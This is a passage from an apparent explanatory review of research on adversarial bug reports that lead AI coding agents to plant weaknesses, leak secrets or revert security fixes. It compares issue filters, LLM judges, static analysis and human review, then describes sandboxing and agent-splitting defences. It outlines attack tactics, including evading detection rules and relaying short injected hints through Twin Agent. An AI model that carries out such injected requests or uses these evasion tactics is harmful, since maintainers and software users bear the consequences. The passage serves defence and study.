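| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed format | 10 (20%) | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain text | 12 (24%) | 34 |
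| o4-mini, fixed format | 18 (35%) | 1 |
| o4-mini, plain text | 24 (47%) | 3 |

The safety classifiers were almost no help in detecting malicious reports. GPT-4.1-mini with plain-text answers flagged a larger share of honest reports than of malicious ones. This may be partly because the prompt used the word "problematic", which also describes a vague or badly written bug report.

The best filter, o4-mini with plain-text answers, flagged the crudest attacks most often. It flagged 8 of the 10 reports that asked for test code that would leak secrets and 8 of the 14 that asked for insecure code in the program. It flagged 6 of the 14 complaints about a security fix and none of the requests for irrelevant work.

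Przymus and colleagues recommend the fixed format, which caught fewer attacks but raised only one false alarm. That alarm may have been justified, because the issue asked about bypassing a security control.

Flagging a report if any of the filters flags it would have caught 32 of the 51 malicious reports (63%). But if the filters include GPT-4.1-mini with plain-text answers, this rule would also flag at least a third of honest reports. Including that model would catch few additional malicious reports, since o4-mini generally flagged everything it did.

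### Why the text looks harmless

Chen and colleagues tried three more filters on the issues from SWExploit, their ten-round attack. Each filter checks for something these issues don't contain.

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case the older GPT-2. It works against attacks that rely on strings of gibberish. SWExploit's model-written text is less surprising than a typical honest report, so the filter did worse than random guessing. A project could in principle reverse the filter and flag the least surprising reports, but it would then also flag honest users who had a language model tidy up their English.

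The second filter was Detoxify, a detector for toxic comments. On a set with equal numbers of honest and adversarial issues, its accuracy was 50–52% and it caught almost no attacks. The adversarial issues contain no insults or threats and don't openly ask for anything harmful.

The third defence paraphrases each issue before the agent reads it. This can break attacks that depend on exact wording, but a good paraphrase of a SWExploit issue keeps the false requirement along with the real bug. For mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, paraphrasing lowered the share of patches with the payload from 77% to 75%. The share of bugs fixed fell from 42% to 39%, a slightly larger drop.

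The harm in an adversarial issue depends on what the requested change would do in a particular program. Removing a length check can be harmless in one function but reopen a vulnerability in another, and a filter that receives only the issue text cannot tell these cases apart. Honest developers also ask for extra logging, configuration hooks and the removal of troublesome checks, so the same sentence can appear in an honest report and a malicious one. Honest reports about security problems are also full of words that a filter is likely to flag.

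### Do better instructions help?

A more capable model can reason about what the requested code would do. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge, asking it to classify each item as safe or malicious. Its accuracy ranged from 60% to 71%. The best F1 score was 0.68 out of a possible 1. F1 is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct.

The false alarm rate can be calculated from the two scores Chen and colleagues report, because the test set was balanced. The judge caught roughly 59–68% of the attacks and flagged 20–43% of the honest cases. A project that used it would have to check at least a fifth of its honest issues by hand.

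Trad and colleagues used two prompts to test four judges on SWEADV, their set of 750 adversarial issues. The general prompt asked for a classification and gave little context. The guided prompt listed warning signs, such as invented functions, weakened checks, unsafe handling of outside input, and behaviour hidden behind a configuration setting. Both prompts told the judge not to flag an issue just for being vague or badly written.

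The guided prompt raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 62.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 66.0%, followed by a Gemini 3 model (63.6%), GPT-4o (61.1%) and DeepSeek-R (58.6%). Requests that planted a denial-of-service weakness were the hardest to detect, probably because a slow text-matching pattern looks like ordinary input validation.

These accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of 750 adversarial issues and the 150 originals, on which a judge that flagged everything would be 83% accurate. If that was the test set, Sonnet 4.6 caught about 60% of the attacks with the guided prompt, compared with about 27% with the general prompt. The guided prompt flagged only about three of the 150 honest issues, no more than the general prompt did. This is a better result than its 66% accuracy suggests.

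The same people designed the attacks and wrote the list of warning signs, so a project that doesn't know what attacks to expect would probably be worse at detecting them. An attacker can also check a draft with a public model and revise it until the model no longer flags it.

### What static analysis can find

Static analysis programs check the patch instead of the issue. Of the five projects in the study of invented bugs, only requests and scikit-learn already used one, GitHub's CodeQL. Przymus and colleagues turned it on for all five with its default settings, and it flagged none of the 51 patches.

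Some of CodeQL's misses are unsurprising. A reversed security fix deletes code, which may leave nothing for CodeQL to match, and a pointless refactoring isn't a vulnerability. But CodeQL also missed the patches with code that leaks secrets. Its default rules may be better at finding outside input that reaches a dangerous function than at finding leaked secrets.

Trad and colleagues tested their successful patches with Bandit and Semgrep, two programs that match code against rules. Bandit caught few of the patches. Semgrep flagged 31.6–39.6% of them, depending on the model that wrote them. It worked best on system commands and unsafe deserialisation, where the patch calls a function known to be dangerous. It was weaker on file paths and denial of service, where the danger depends on context.

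Semgrep, a rule-based static analysis tool, is worth using because it catches a third of successful attacks, takes few resources to run, and almost never interrupts anyone. Trad and colleagues' scores imply that it raised no false alarms on 298 correct patches for honest issues, so its true false alarm rate is probably below about 1%. They conclude that rule-based static analysis is not effective here, which is true if a project relies on it alone.

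An attacker can try to evade detection rules, for instance by writing code that assembles the name of a dangerous function only at runtime, as one of Chen and colleagues' sample payloads does.

Chen and colleagues suggest a different check for payloads that run only on a trigger. A project could refuse a patch if the tests never run some of its new branches. In the date-handling library, a coverage tool would report the branch that leads to the payload. Nobody has tested this check against adversarial issues. It would create extra work because legitimate patches often contain untested error handling, and an attacker could get around it by asking the agent to write a harmless-looking test for the branch.

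### AI reviewers

Przymus and colleagues also had GitHub Copilot review each pull request. Copilot made security-related comments on 30 of the 51 patches (59%), including all ten that planted leaks in test code. A maintainer would have noticed far fewer, because of where the comments appeared:

| Type of comment | Patches with a security comment |
|---|---|
| Main review, shown prominently | 1 |
| Attached to a file | 15 |
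| Low confidence, hidden until someone opens it | 17 |
| Any of these | 30 |

(The study's text gives 27 patches for comments attached to files, but its results table shows that only 15 of those comments concerned security, and only 15 fits the total.)

The patch in the Django example deleted a security check, which Copilot's summary described as "now-unused". Copilot hid three further comments because of low confidence. A maintainer who read only the summary would have been reassured.

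The 59% is also not a detection rate in the usual sense, because Copilot comments on legitimate patches too, and the researchers did not measure how often it raises security concerns about them. Someone still has to read each comment and decide whether it matters.

The LLM judges in Trad and colleagues' study did no better on patches. Their average accuracy was 55.4%, and their scores imply that they caught 42–49% of the successful attacks. They received the patch and the static analysis results but not the issue, so they could not check whether fixing the bug required the extra function.

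### Reading the issue and the patch together

Trad and colleagues then gave the judges the issue, the patch and the static analysis results together. Average accuracy rose to 65.9%, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 75.8%, the best result on SWEADV. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, assuming that the patch tests used every successful attack patch and every correct patch for an original issue. The published figures closely match those totals.

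| Detector | Material | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, general prompt | Issue | 38.6% | 27% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, guided prompt | Issue | 66.0% | 60% | 2% |
| Bandit | Patch | 29.3% | 11% | 1% |
| Semgrep | Patch | 49.5% | 36% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Patch, static analysis results | 55.2% | 46% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Issue, patch, static analysis results | 75.8% | 70% | 3% |

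Adding the issue raised the share of successful attacks caught from 46% to 70% and also reduced false alarms, presumably because the judge could compare the patch with the bug it was meant to fix. The same detector reached 98.1% accuracy on the SWExploit issues, but most of those were the crude reconstructions from the re-run, so this result shows little about how well it would detect the original attack.

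Combining methods helped Przymus and colleagues too. Their best filter and Copilot's comments together caught 35 of the 51 attacks (69%), assuming a person acts on every security comment. Using all the filters raised this to 37. Treating a failed test suite as an alarm would add two or three more. The attacks that the best filter and Copilot both missed included all five requests for irrelevant work, four of the eight pointless refactorings and five of the 14 reversed security fixes.

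### What the judges missed

Trad and colleagues examined 600 attacks that the combined detectors missed, sampled evenly across the four judges, the three repair models and the five weaknesses. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the judges' explanations and checked some of its decisions by hand.

| Judge's reason for accepting the patch | Cases |
|---|---|
| The payload looked like part of an ordinary bug fix or feature | 359 |
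| The issue contained no explicit malicious intent | 161 |
| The change was plausible as a security, audit or compatibility measure | 21 |
| The code was dangerous, but only as bad engineering | 19 |
| The patch or static analysis results did not support an alarm | 18 |
| The change was plausible as testing or configuration infrastructure | 17 |
| The case was ambiguous | 5 |

In one of the 359 cases, the issue asked for an option to skip certain checks. The patch added the option but also searched the machine's environment variables for secrets and wrote hashes of them to disk. The judge accepted the whole patch because the requested option made sense.

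The 161 cases in the second row suggest that asking about the author's intent was unhelpful. An attacker has no reason to state her intent, and a maintainer doesn't need to know it, because a line that runs outside text as a command is equally dangerous whether its author is malicious or careless. The 19 judgements of "bad engineering" support this, since the judge found the dangerous code but let it pass because it seemed to be an honest mistake.

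It would be better to check whether the patch does anything security-sensitive that fixing the reported bug doesn't require. Trad and colleagues come close to this idea when they describe the main failure as a poor comparison between the repair goal and the added code. They did not test a prompt built around that comparison, so it is unknown how much it would help.

### Reminding the agent about security

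A project can also try to make the agent itself more careful. Peng and colleagues appended insecure advice to real issues and found that adding a security reminder to the agent's prompt had only a weak effect.

A general reminder probably fails for the same reason as a general filter. An agent reminded to write secure code can still add a line that logs a variable, because it doesn't classify the line as insecure. It also has a specific instruction to add the line, while the reminder doesn't specify any change to avoid.

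Przymus and colleagues propose more specific rules, such as never changing authentication code and never reverting a security fix. A project could put these rules in the agent's prompt or check the finished patch against them. Checking the patch seems more promising for catching reverted fixes, because a script could compare the deleted lines with the project's record of past security patches without having to judge the issue report. The researchers did not test either approach.

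### How many alarms would be real?

Malicious issues are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a project receives 10,000 issues and 10 are malicious. The best filter in the study of invented bugs caught 47% of attacks and flagged 3% of honest reports, so it would flag about five attacks and 300 honest reports. One alarm in 65 would be real, and the other five attacks would reach the agent.

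The general formula is:

```
share of alarms that are real = p × c / ( p × c + (1 − p) × f )
```

Here *p* is the share of issues that are malicious, *c* is the share of attacks caught, and *f* is the share of honest issues flagged. With *p* fixed at one in 1,000, the issue filters compare as follows:

| Filter | Attacks caught | Honest issues flagged | Real alarms per 10,000 issues | False alarms | Real share |
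|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, fixed format | 35% | 1% | 3.5 | 100 | 1 in 29 |
| Sonnet 4.6, guided prompt | 60% | 2% | 6.0 | 200 | 1 in 34 |
| o4-mini, plain text | 47% | 3% | 4.7 | 300 | 1 in 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, most accurate result | 62% | 20% | 6.2 | 2,000 | 1 in 320 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain text | 24% | 34% | 2.4 | 3,400 | 1 in 1,400 |

The catch rates come from different sets of attacks, so the table does not compare the models fairly. The false alarm rates are also imprecise. Three false alarms in 100 reports are compatible with a true rate of 0.6% to 8.5%. At the low end, one alarm in 14 would be real, and at the high end, one in 180. All 100 reports also came from a single project.

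The o4-mini filter would have to flag no more than about one in 2,100 benign reports for half of its alarms to be correct. A test on 100 reports can't show whether a filter's false alarm rate is that low.

An ordinary project probably receives fewer than one malicious issue in 1,000. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack in 3.3 million posts, and at that rate only about one in 210,000 of the o4-mini filter's alarms would be real. Their count is a minimum, and well-known projects attract more attacks, but most maintainers who install such a filter would never see it catch an attack.

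The impact of false alarms depends on how the project handles them. If flagged issues wait for a person to read them, the o4-mini filter would send about 3% of issues to a maintainer, which is manageable. The greater risk is fatigue, because a maintainer who has seen 64 harmless alarms is likely to dismiss the next one without much thought. Przymus and colleagues cite this as a reason projects end up turning filters off.

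Missed detections matter more than false alarms when an attacker is determined, because the attacker can submit more than one version of an issue. If each version has a 47% chance of being caught, and the chances are independent, at least one of two versions gets through 78% of the time.

### Do people read the patches?

Detectors matter less if maintainers read patches carefully. The two expert readers in the study of invented bugs thought a closer look would expose most of the attacks, so the protection from human review depends largely on how often reviewers look that closely.

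Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents wrote in 2025. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them, all from repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from other AI agents, and people took a visible part in the remaining 15.9%.

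When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repositories, people took part in 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by humans, so the low overall figure doesn't show that people neglect agents' code in particular. That figure may partly reflect which repositories use agents most. It also depends heavily on one product, because OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). A maintainer can also read a patch carefully and merge it without leaving a comment, which the study would count as no review.

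In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite result with the same collection by looking separately at pull requests opened by an agent's own account. Of the 4,751 merged, only 83 (1.7%) had no comment or review from a person. Maintainers rejected nearly half of all such pull requests. When a person opened the pull request after working with an agent, 79% of the merged ones had no outside comment or review, compared with 19.8% for code that people wrote without an agent.

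Part of this gap probably comes from how Gao and colleagues count. They leave out comments by whoever opened the pull request. If Copilot opens it, the developer who assigned the task counts as an outside reviewer. If she runs an agent on her own machine and opens the pull request herself, her reading doesn't count, even though one person may have checked the code in both cases. Gao and colleagues also count general comments, whereas Duma and colleagues concentrate on reviews, which may explain why their totals differ.

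The 1.7% figure is more relevant to attacks through issues when a project assigns the issue to an agent such as Copilot, which opens the pull request under its own account. In 2025, almost every merged patch of this kind got some human attention. Developers may have become more trusting since then. They merged only 55.3% of these pull requests in 2025, while GitHub put the merge rate for all agent-started pull requests at 90% in September 2026, though its figure covers a different mix of projects, including private ones.

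People can comment on a pull request without reviewing its security. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on humans' pull requests. The researchers grouped brief approvals with detailed criticism in the remaining comments because they could not reliably separate the two.

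Some evidence suggests that reviewers take agents' code seriously. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or code that needed more corrections. But research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 22.7% of the static analysis warnings introduced by agents were still present in the latest version of the code.

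All of these studies count comments, reviews and merges, and none measured how often a reviewer notices a planted weakness. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such research offers limited insight into how individual reviewers assess an agent's changes.

Human review would probably stop crude attacks in any project where someone reads both the issue and the patch. It is much less likely to stop a patch that reverses a security fix in response to a believable complaint, or one that adds an extra log line to a working repair. Such patches can be short and plausibly explained in the issue, so a reviewer may accept them for the same reason that the LLM judges accepted most of the attacks they missed.

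A maintainer has an advantage over the judges because she knows what the library is for. She may wonder why a date parser needs to read a command from the environment, even if the issue gives a reason. But she has to compare the patch with the bug to notice this, and a reviewer who only checks that the tests pass and the crash is gone will miss it.

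## Can a system be built so that a malicious issue gains little?

Filters and reviewers miss some malicious issues, so a project also needs defences that work when nobody has spotted the attack. Restricting what the agent can do gives it fewer ways to cause harm if it follows malicious instructions. Such restrictions can protect the machine and its credentials well, but they protect the code less, because the agent has to act on the bug report to fix the bug.

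### Removing steps from an attack

Six common defences each remove a step that an attacker relies on:

| Defence | Step it removes | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted people can start the agent | A stranger starts a run by posting an issue | No instant triage, because somebody has to look at each issue first |
| Few tools | The agent turns the attacker's text into commands or edits | The agent can't do work that nobody planned for |
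| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The attacker uses a stolen credential later or elsewhere | More credentials to set up and renew |
| Sandbox with restricted network access | The agent downloads the attacker's code or sends data out | Builds fail if they need a blocked site |
| No cache shared with release jobs | A hijacked job passes altered files to a job that can publish | Release jobs take longer because they download dependencies again |
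| Human approval before workflows run and before a merge | The patch's code runs with secrets, or reaches users | Fixes wait for a person |

Limiting who can start the agent would have stopped the attack on Cline, whose triage bot ran for any GitHub user. It doesn't help when a trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's text. Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*, asks whether the instruction in that case came from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how an attacker can use an issue to trick Copilot into adding a backdoor (a hidden way in) once a maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot.

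Reading the issue first doesn't always protect the maintainer either. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a flaw in Copilot's agent that hid the malicious text from the maintainer when she assigned the issue, even if she fetched the raw issue from GitHub. A project can prevent this kind of attack by giving the agent exactly the version the maintainer approved.

Restricting tools works best for triage, because the task is small. An agent that labels issues only needs to read one issue and return a label from a fixed list. An ordinary script can then check the label and apply it. This is safer than giving the agent permission to label issues, since on GitHub the same permission covers editing them.

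Credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage after a theft. If Cline's nightly token had worked only for a separate nightly package, the thief couldn't have used it to publish a main release. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with alerts when a key makes requests from a new address. Short-lived tokens help less, because a hijacked agent can use a token while the job is still running.

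Microsoft also recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that fixes strangers' bugs has to read untrusted text and change code, so it must not have access to secrets or sensitive systems. A project can apply the rule without predicting what an attacker will write, but an agent that follows it can still produce a harmful patch.

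### What Copilot cloud agent does

In *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub describes how its own product combines several of these defences:

- The agent never receives comments from people without write access, who can't start it either. An outsider therefore has only the title and body of an issue to work with.
- GitHub removes hidden characters and HTML comments before the agent receives the text.
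- The agent can push to a single branch and can't run Git's push command directly.
- It can't approve or merge its pull request, or mark it as ready for review.
- Whoever asked for the pull request can't approve it, so a project that requires an approval needs another person.

In addition, Copilot doesn't automatically receive the project's CI/CD secrets, and GitHub revokes its access token when the session ends, according to Zhade.

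By default, Copilot holds workflows until a person approves them. This blocks attacks that use a patch's test code to leak secrets, but only if that person notices the malicious test. A project can also switch the requirement off.

Zhade wrote in November 2025 that GitHub tried to filter out hidden text, but Guan's attack on Copilot, published in April 2026, used an HTML comment. Either the filter had a gap or Guan ran his test before GitHub introduced it. Removing HTML comments does stop attacks that depend on them. In Nakibly and Babo's offline test, only one model followed any of the 43 hidden attacks, and it followed none after the researchers removed the comments. This result was almost inevitable because the attack text was in the comments. Such a filter does not stop a harmful request written in visible text.

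Copilot's firewall has wider gaps. According to GitHub's documentation, it covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or programs that start during setup. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that projects shouldn't treat it as a complete solution.

The firewall's default list also permits the main package registries, such as those for JavaScript and Python, because most builds need them. Anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker could put malicious code there and use an issue to get the agent to install it. Copilot checks new dependencies against a database of known malware, but a just-published package won't be in it. A stricter list would stop the download, but it would also break many ordinary builds. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a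 warning to the pull request that shows the reviewer the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

For automations, which start Copilot without a person, the creator also chooses which tools the agent can use. However, only the creator can see the automation, so even the repository's administrators can't. They can see the sessions it starts, but may not learn beforehand that a colleague has opened an automation to outsiders.

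Most of these safeguards protect the machine, the credentials and the main branch. Copilot relies on CodeQL, a second model's review and a human reviewer to catch weaknesses in the patch itself. CodeQL and the second model were unreliable on the patches for invented bugs, so catching these weaknesses still depends heavily on the human reviewer.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a product for projects that run agents in their own workflows, has a more thorough design. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) explains its architecture. GitHub's engineers assume that the agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse any channel it has.

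In an ordinary workflow, all the programs in a job share one machine and can often reach the same secrets. Agentic Workflows divide the job among several containers:

1. The agent runs in a container without credentials.
2. When the agent needs its language model, it sends the request to a proxy in another container. The proxy holds the key and forwards the request.
3. When it needs information from GitHub, it asks a gateway, which holds the access token and permits only reading.
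4. Other internet traffic passes through a firewall with a list of permitted sites.
5. If the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it can only submit a proposal.
6. After the agent has stopped, fixed checks filter the proposals. They reject types of change that the project hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links.

GitHub also lists a separate job that scans the proposals for threats before any changes are made. A different job then makes the approved changes, using permissions that the agent never had. GitHub was still revising the rules for this last stage in October 2026, when it published a working draft of the *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026).

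This design would have blocked several of the attacks on live workflows. The attacks on Claude Code's triage bot and on Copilot relied on finding credentials in other programs on the same machine, but this design runs those programs in separate containers. Its limit on pull requests also reduces how much reviewer time one run can waste, though an attacker can file more issues.

GitHub acknowledges a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and the project's files, and reinstalling them inside the container would be slow and require access to more websites. So GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. The agent gets its tools, but the project has to trust that GitHub hid every sensitive folder.

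GitHub's account of the design includes no measured attack rates, so it is hard to judge how well the design works in practice. Claude Code's protections failed because they covered its shell commands but not its file-reading tool, and a similar oversight could weaken these containers. Ordinary workflows don't get this protection automatically. In March 2026, GitHub announced plans to give them more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

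Even if every container works as intended, a malicious issue can lead the agent to write insecure code and submit it in a pull request, which is the output a bug-fixing agent is supposed to produce. That code can pass all of these checks because none of them compares it with what the project needs.

### The issue has to influence the patch

A project could completely prevent a malicious issue from influencing the agent that edits the code by never showing that agent the issue. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with one agent that read the issue but couldn't act, and another that could edit the code but learned nothing about the issue. No attack succeeded, but the agents didn't fix any bugs.

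The attacker and the honest reporter use the same channel, so closing it stops both. Researchers have therefore tried to make the channel narrow enough to exclude an attack but wide enough for a bug report. Two designs from overlapping teams at the University of California, Berkeley, show how much information a repair needs. Both teams tested them with the model GPT-5.2 on bugs from SWE-bench Lite:

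| What the editing agent learns from the issue | Bugs fixed | Fixed by an ordinary agent | Attack success rate | Same, for an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Hu and colleagues) | 0.0% | 61.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Numbers and choices from fixed lists (Jacob and colleagues) | 45.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters (Hu and colleagues) | 62.5% | 61.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

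In these tests, an attack succeeds if the agent carries out an obvious extra instruction, such as creating an unrelated file.

### Numbers instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) describes a design in which no free text passes between the agents. They can pass values such as numbers or choices from a list that the developers wrote in advance, because these can't contain an instruction.

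An isolated agent reads the issue, explores the code and fills in a form. It chooses the type of bug from about 50 categories, estimates the size of the repair, and gives the file numbers and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning agent, which never sees the issue, uses the form to write three possible repair plans. A judge that has read the issue then picks one plan but can return only its number. Another agent, which also never sees the issue, writes the patch from the form and the chosen plan.

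The form blocked every test attack, but the number of bugs fixed fell from 123 of 180 (68.3%) to 81 (45.0%). The form can record, for example, that something is wrong near line 40, but not that the user expects an empty list. Many fixes apparently require such details. Jacob and colleagues point out that 45.0% is still close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved without any defence.

The researchers also exclude attacks that rely on false information. Their form would make it hard to request a particular helper function or log line, because it has no field for one. A complaint about a security fix might still get through. The isolated agent could mark the lines of the security check as faulty and choose "incorrect conditional logic" as the bug type. If one of the three plans removed the check, the judge, which has read the complaint, would have reason to prefer that plan. The researchers didn't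 test this, but the example shows that a channel without text can still direct an agent to the wrong code.

### How Twin Agent works

Hu and colleagues allow text but keep it short. They borrow an idea from video compression, which can save space by storing only the changes from one frame to the next. In Twin Agent, the agent that reads the issue also sees everything the editing agent has done, so it needs to send only what the other agent is missing. Each step works as follows:

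1. The Explore Agent reads the issue, the repository and the Safe Agent's work so far.
2. It writes the command it would run next, which the harness doesn't execute. It can also write a hint of up to 100 characters.
3. The harness shortens or blocks a hint that exceeds the limit. A separate model then checks the hint and blocks it if it looks like an injection.
4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, chooses a command and runs it. It never sees the issue. Its prompt describes hints as untrusted background information and permits only a minimal repair that evidence in the repository supports.
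5. Both agents see the result of the command, and the next step begins.

For the date-handling library, an early hint might name the function that crashes on an empty string. After the Safe Agent reproduces the crash, another hint might add that the function should return an empty list. The reporter's script runs only if its content reaches the Safe Agent through the hints.

Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs and the ordinary agent fixed 61.2%, a difference of about three bugs, so the two performed about equally well. The attack success rate fell from 97.0% to 0.0%, though the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%. The extra agent roughly doubled the cost per bug.

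The results were less consistent outside software repair. In a test with office and finance tools, two of 60 attacks succeeded, down from six with the ordinary agent. In a simulated Slack workspace, the share of tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

### What happens when the attacker knows the design?

The zero comes from attacks written for an ordinary agent, but Hu and colleagues also built an attack for Twin Agent. They had an attacking model write and revise short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to create or delete a file. They then wrote issues with instructions for the Explore Agent to copy these hints word for word, which it did every time.

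The checking model let no malicious hint through in 175 of the 232 runs. At least one hint got past it in the other 57, and the Safe Agent eventually carried out the action in 11 of those, or about a fifth. The attack therefore succeeded in 4.7% of all runs.

The researchers repeated each of the 11 successful attacks five times, and none of the 55 repeats worked. They conclude that the successes were random. The attack could still do harm, since zero out of 55 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6.5%. If each issue had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who filed 15 would succeed at least once about half the time, though someone might notice the attempts.

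An attacker could also spread an instruction over several hints. The 100-character limit applies to each step, so 30 steps allow up to 3,000 characters, which is longer than many bug reports. Hu and colleagues didn't optimise an attack across several steps because of the cost. They also state that the design offers no formal guarantee. It relies on their observation that short injections rarely work on the strongest current models, which could change if attackers learn to write better ones.

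### Could a hint carry a harmful requirement?

In all of these attacks, the attacker asks for something unrelated to the repair. An attacker might not need a trick if the insecure requirement looks like part of the repair. If the attacker writes in the issue that the date library should log every value it receives, the Explore Agent may treat this as part of the task and pass it on. The request is about 40 characters long, well within the limit.

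The checking model would probably have little basis for rejecting the hint. It is prompted to judge whether a hint could cause changes irrelevant to the bug, but it receives only the hint, and logging is a normal part of debugging. In other researchers' tests, models given the full text of adversarial issues also missed many of the attacks.

The Safe Agent's instructions offer more protection because they allow only changes that evidence in the repository supports. In the ten-round attack, a false traceback blames the crash on a missing function. The Safe Agent would reproduce the real crash, find no code that calls that function, and have good reason to leave the function out. It also wouldn't see the long, persuasive story that surrounds the request in the issue.

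This instruction doesn't help when the code doesn't show what the correct behaviour is. Nothing in the repository shows whether an empty string should produce an empty list, so the Safe Agent has to accept the hint in an honest issue. If it accepts hints about expected behaviour, it may also accept a malicious issue's hint that a length check rejects valid pages. It could run the function, see the error and conclude that the complaint is true.

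Twin Agent would therefore probably reduce attacks that need a detailed payload, such as a helper function with a hidden trigger. It would help less against a request to add a log line or remove a check, which needs only a few words. Hu and colleagues didn't test either kind of attack, so the 0.0% isn't evidence that Twin Agent prevents planted weaknesses.

### Controls on the patch

If the issue must influence the patch, a project can still restrict which changes it accepts. The main proposals differ in what they could catch and in how much evidence supports them:

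| Proposal | What it could catch | Tested on adversarial issues? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on protected code | Removed security fixes, changes to login code | No |
| A check that the bug requires each change | Extra log lines, helper functions and hooks | No |
| The project's own tests | Removed fixes that have a test | Yes; 12 of 51 patches failed |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns | Yes; it flagged between none and about 40% of patches, depending on the tool and study |
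| Records of where a patch came from | Nothing directly, but they help an investigation | No |

A project's standing instructions to the agent could include the rules that Przymus and colleagues suggest, such as a ban on reversing security fixes. GitHub supports such instructions for Copilot, but the researchers note that GitHub's documentation gives no evidence of the instructions' effect on security.

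Even a rule that caught every reversed security fix would have stopped only 13 of the 46 successful patches in the study. The rule would also block legitimate work, since developers sometimes replace an old fix with a better one. A sensible compromise is to require a second reviewer for changes to protected code instead of forbidding them.

The project could check whether the fix needs each part of the patch by undoing one part at a time and rerunning the tests and the reproduction script. Suppose the patch for the date library also logs every input. With the log line removed, the crash doesn't return and every test passes, so the check would flag the line for a person to review. It would also flag a hook or helper function that the fix doesn't need.

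This method would raise many false alarms, because legitimate patches often include comments, error handling or tidying that no test covers. The attacker can also make her payload seem necessary by supplying a reproduction script that fails without it, as the ten-round attack does. To prevent this, the project would need to write its own test for the bug instead of relying on the reporter's script. The method also fails when the issue complains about a security check, because deleting the check is the entire requested fix.

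Security tests cover that last case better, because a test written for a security fix fails if the fix is removed. A project could reject any change that makes one of these tests fail, and prevent the agent from editing them. It would have to write tests for old fixes that lack them. This is tedious, but the original vulnerability shows what to test.

Przymus and colleagues also recommend recording each patch's origin: the issue, the agent that wrote the code, and the results of any filters and tests. They connect this with SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was built, and Sigstore, a system for signing software. If a project later discovers that an account was malicious, it can use these records to find every patch that began with that account's issues, although the records don't stop a harmful patch.

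Copilot already keeps part of this record. GitHub signs the agent's commits (saved sets of changes) and links each one to the session's log. It lists the person who assigned the task as co-author, but that person may not have written the issue. The project should also save the exact text the agent received, because the reporter can edit the issue afterwards. Without that copy, an investigator could verify the signature and see every command the agent ran, but have no evidence of the request that led to those commands.
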